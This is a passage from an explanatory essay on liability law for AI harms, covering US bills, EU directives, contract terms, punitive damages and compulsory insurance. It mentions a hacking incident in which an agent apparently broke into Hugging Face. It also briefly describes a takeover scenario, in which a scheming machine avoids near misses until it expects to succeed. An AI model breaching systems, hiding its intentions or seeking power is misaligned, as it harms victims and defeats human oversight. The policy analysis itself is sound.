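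On 1 October, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the intent requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

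Under such a law, a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to enter Hugging Face. The company was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they might be able to hack. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, much like a negligence case but with prison as a possible penalty.

The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it as a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators would have to introduce it again. Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has nevertheless told lawmakers that he opposes the exemption from liability that he said AI companies were asking for.

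### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for individuals to claim compensation. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A court judging whether a system is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The court must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology's complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove.

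The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that people do not use only for work. Companies cannot claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It does not cover an unfair refusal of a loan. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence could be important for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even experts.

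A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The court could also have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims depend on each member state's law.

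The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

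These duties cover knowledge, competence and power, three of the four things the loan officer needed for her approval to matter. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, although a bank that gave her two minutes might find it hard to call her oversight effective. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

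### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

AI companies can use contracts to move liability to someone else. Dickinson Wright describes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest providers, which it doesn't name. Under those terms, the business customer is "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake.

Suppose a small travel agency accepts these terms, and its agent damages a hotel's booking system. The hotel never signed the contract, so it can still sue the provider. But if the hotel sues only the agency, the terms may prevent the agency from recovering any of the money from the provider, even if a flaw in the model caused the damage. The agency then pays for a flaw that it could not examine or repair, and the provider, which could have repaired it, has less reason to do so. If the agency goes bankrupt, the hotel may get nothing from it.

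Such terms have some merit, because the provider doesn't know what access each customer gives its agent, and a customer who bears the loss will be more careful with passwords and payments. These reasons justify sharing the cost according to who could have prevented the harm, but not putting all of it on the customer.

Lawmakers can limit these clauses. The European directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. One part of the bill deals with "unconscionable liability limitations".

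### When the harm is too large to pay for

Liability is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of paying may be one of the strongest incentives for prevention. This incentive works for a harm like a broken database but much less well for the permanent replacement of people, because damages deter a company only if it expects that somebody will be able to sue, that a court will be able to enforce its judgment, and that the company will have the money to pay.

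A company's limited assets weaken its incentive to prevent even catastrophes far smaller than extinction. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion could spend $500 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so society should want it. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so the safeguard saves its owners an expected $100 million, and on financial grounds alone they would not buy it.

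After a takeover, there might be no court to hear a liability claim. A general who planned to seize the country with obedient machines would not fear a damages award, because he would expect to control the judges. A machine that took power for its own goals would have no reason to respect a judgment against its developer.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that companies should pay for such risks in advance, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Courts could award them without proof of malice or recklessness.

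Suppose each release of a certain kind has a one in a million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose also that one release in ten causes a near miss that does $5 million of damage. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each near miss, companies would pay an average of $100 million per release for the catastrophic risk, so they would have a financial reason to reduce it.

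The US Constitution may not allow awards of that size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. An award limited to nine times the compensation would be $45 million and cover less than a twentieth of the risk. The court has also compared awards with potential harm, which Weil's supporters could cite in reply, but it meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not plaintiffs in the case.

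Nobody knows the real probability either. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the right award would be $100 billion. A jury would have to choose between such figures after hearing experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. The law did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and it took about four weeks to tell the Australian government. A possible billion-dollar penalty is unlikely to have made it report sooner. The proposal therefore needs compulsory reporting and outside investigators. It also depends on near misses occurring, and a machine that was planning a takeover and had good judgement would avoid causing them until it expected to succeed.

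### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance, so that victims could be compensated even if the company couldn't pay. This might also prevent some harm, since an insurer that had to cover an agent's break-ins would want to inspect the safeguards and could charge a careless developer more. A developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to wait until it found one.

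Insurers base their prices on past losses, and they have few AI losses to study. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reports that the unpredictability of AI models challenges foreseeability and causation, two ideas that insurers depend on. Losses might also arrive all at once. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, but if 10,000 businesses use the same model, one flaw could produce 10,000 claims in a day. High premiums could drive out small developers, leaving only the few companies able to pay them.

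Some states, including California, bar insurers from covering punitive damages, so lawmakers there would have to change that rule before an insurer could pay the awards Weil has in mind. Compulsory insurance has a precedent in the American nuclear industry, but Congress also capped what the industry owes after an accident. A similar cap for AI would bring back the problem that insurance was meant to solve, because companies would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. No insurer could pay for the loss of human control over the future.

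### Losses that break no law

All these rules apply only when there has been a legal wrong, and there may be none if people lose their roles through drift. A translation agency may generally dismiss its translators, as long as it respects their contracts and employment law. A bank may let software decide on loans. If 20 firms drop their human checkers and the colleges that train checkers close, nobody has a legal right to the colleges' survival. A court can compensate a courier for unlawful discrimination, but a citizen has no legal claim merely because her government has stopped needing her.

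AB 316 would make no difference here, because the firms wouldn't need the excuse that a machine acted alone. Each could say that it had acted lawfully and that its own actions had very little effect.

Liability could speed up the replacement of humans with machines. If a hospital's software misses fewer tumours than its doctors do, a patient whose tumour a doctor missed might argue that the hospital was negligent not to use the software. If courts agreed, hospitals would have to use it, and those that kept doctors as well would need to show that the doctors added something. Each judgment could be right for the patient who won it, but together the judgments would make it harder to preserve doctors' skills.

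A regulator with the power to stop a system can use it without waiting for a victim to sue. In July, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. If officials noticed the danger in time, such an order could prevent harm that no court could compensate afterwards.

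A bank that automates its last loan decision is not an emergency. To slow the gradual replacement of people by machines, legislators would have to restrict or tax automation that is lawful today, or require firms to keep people who can still do the work.
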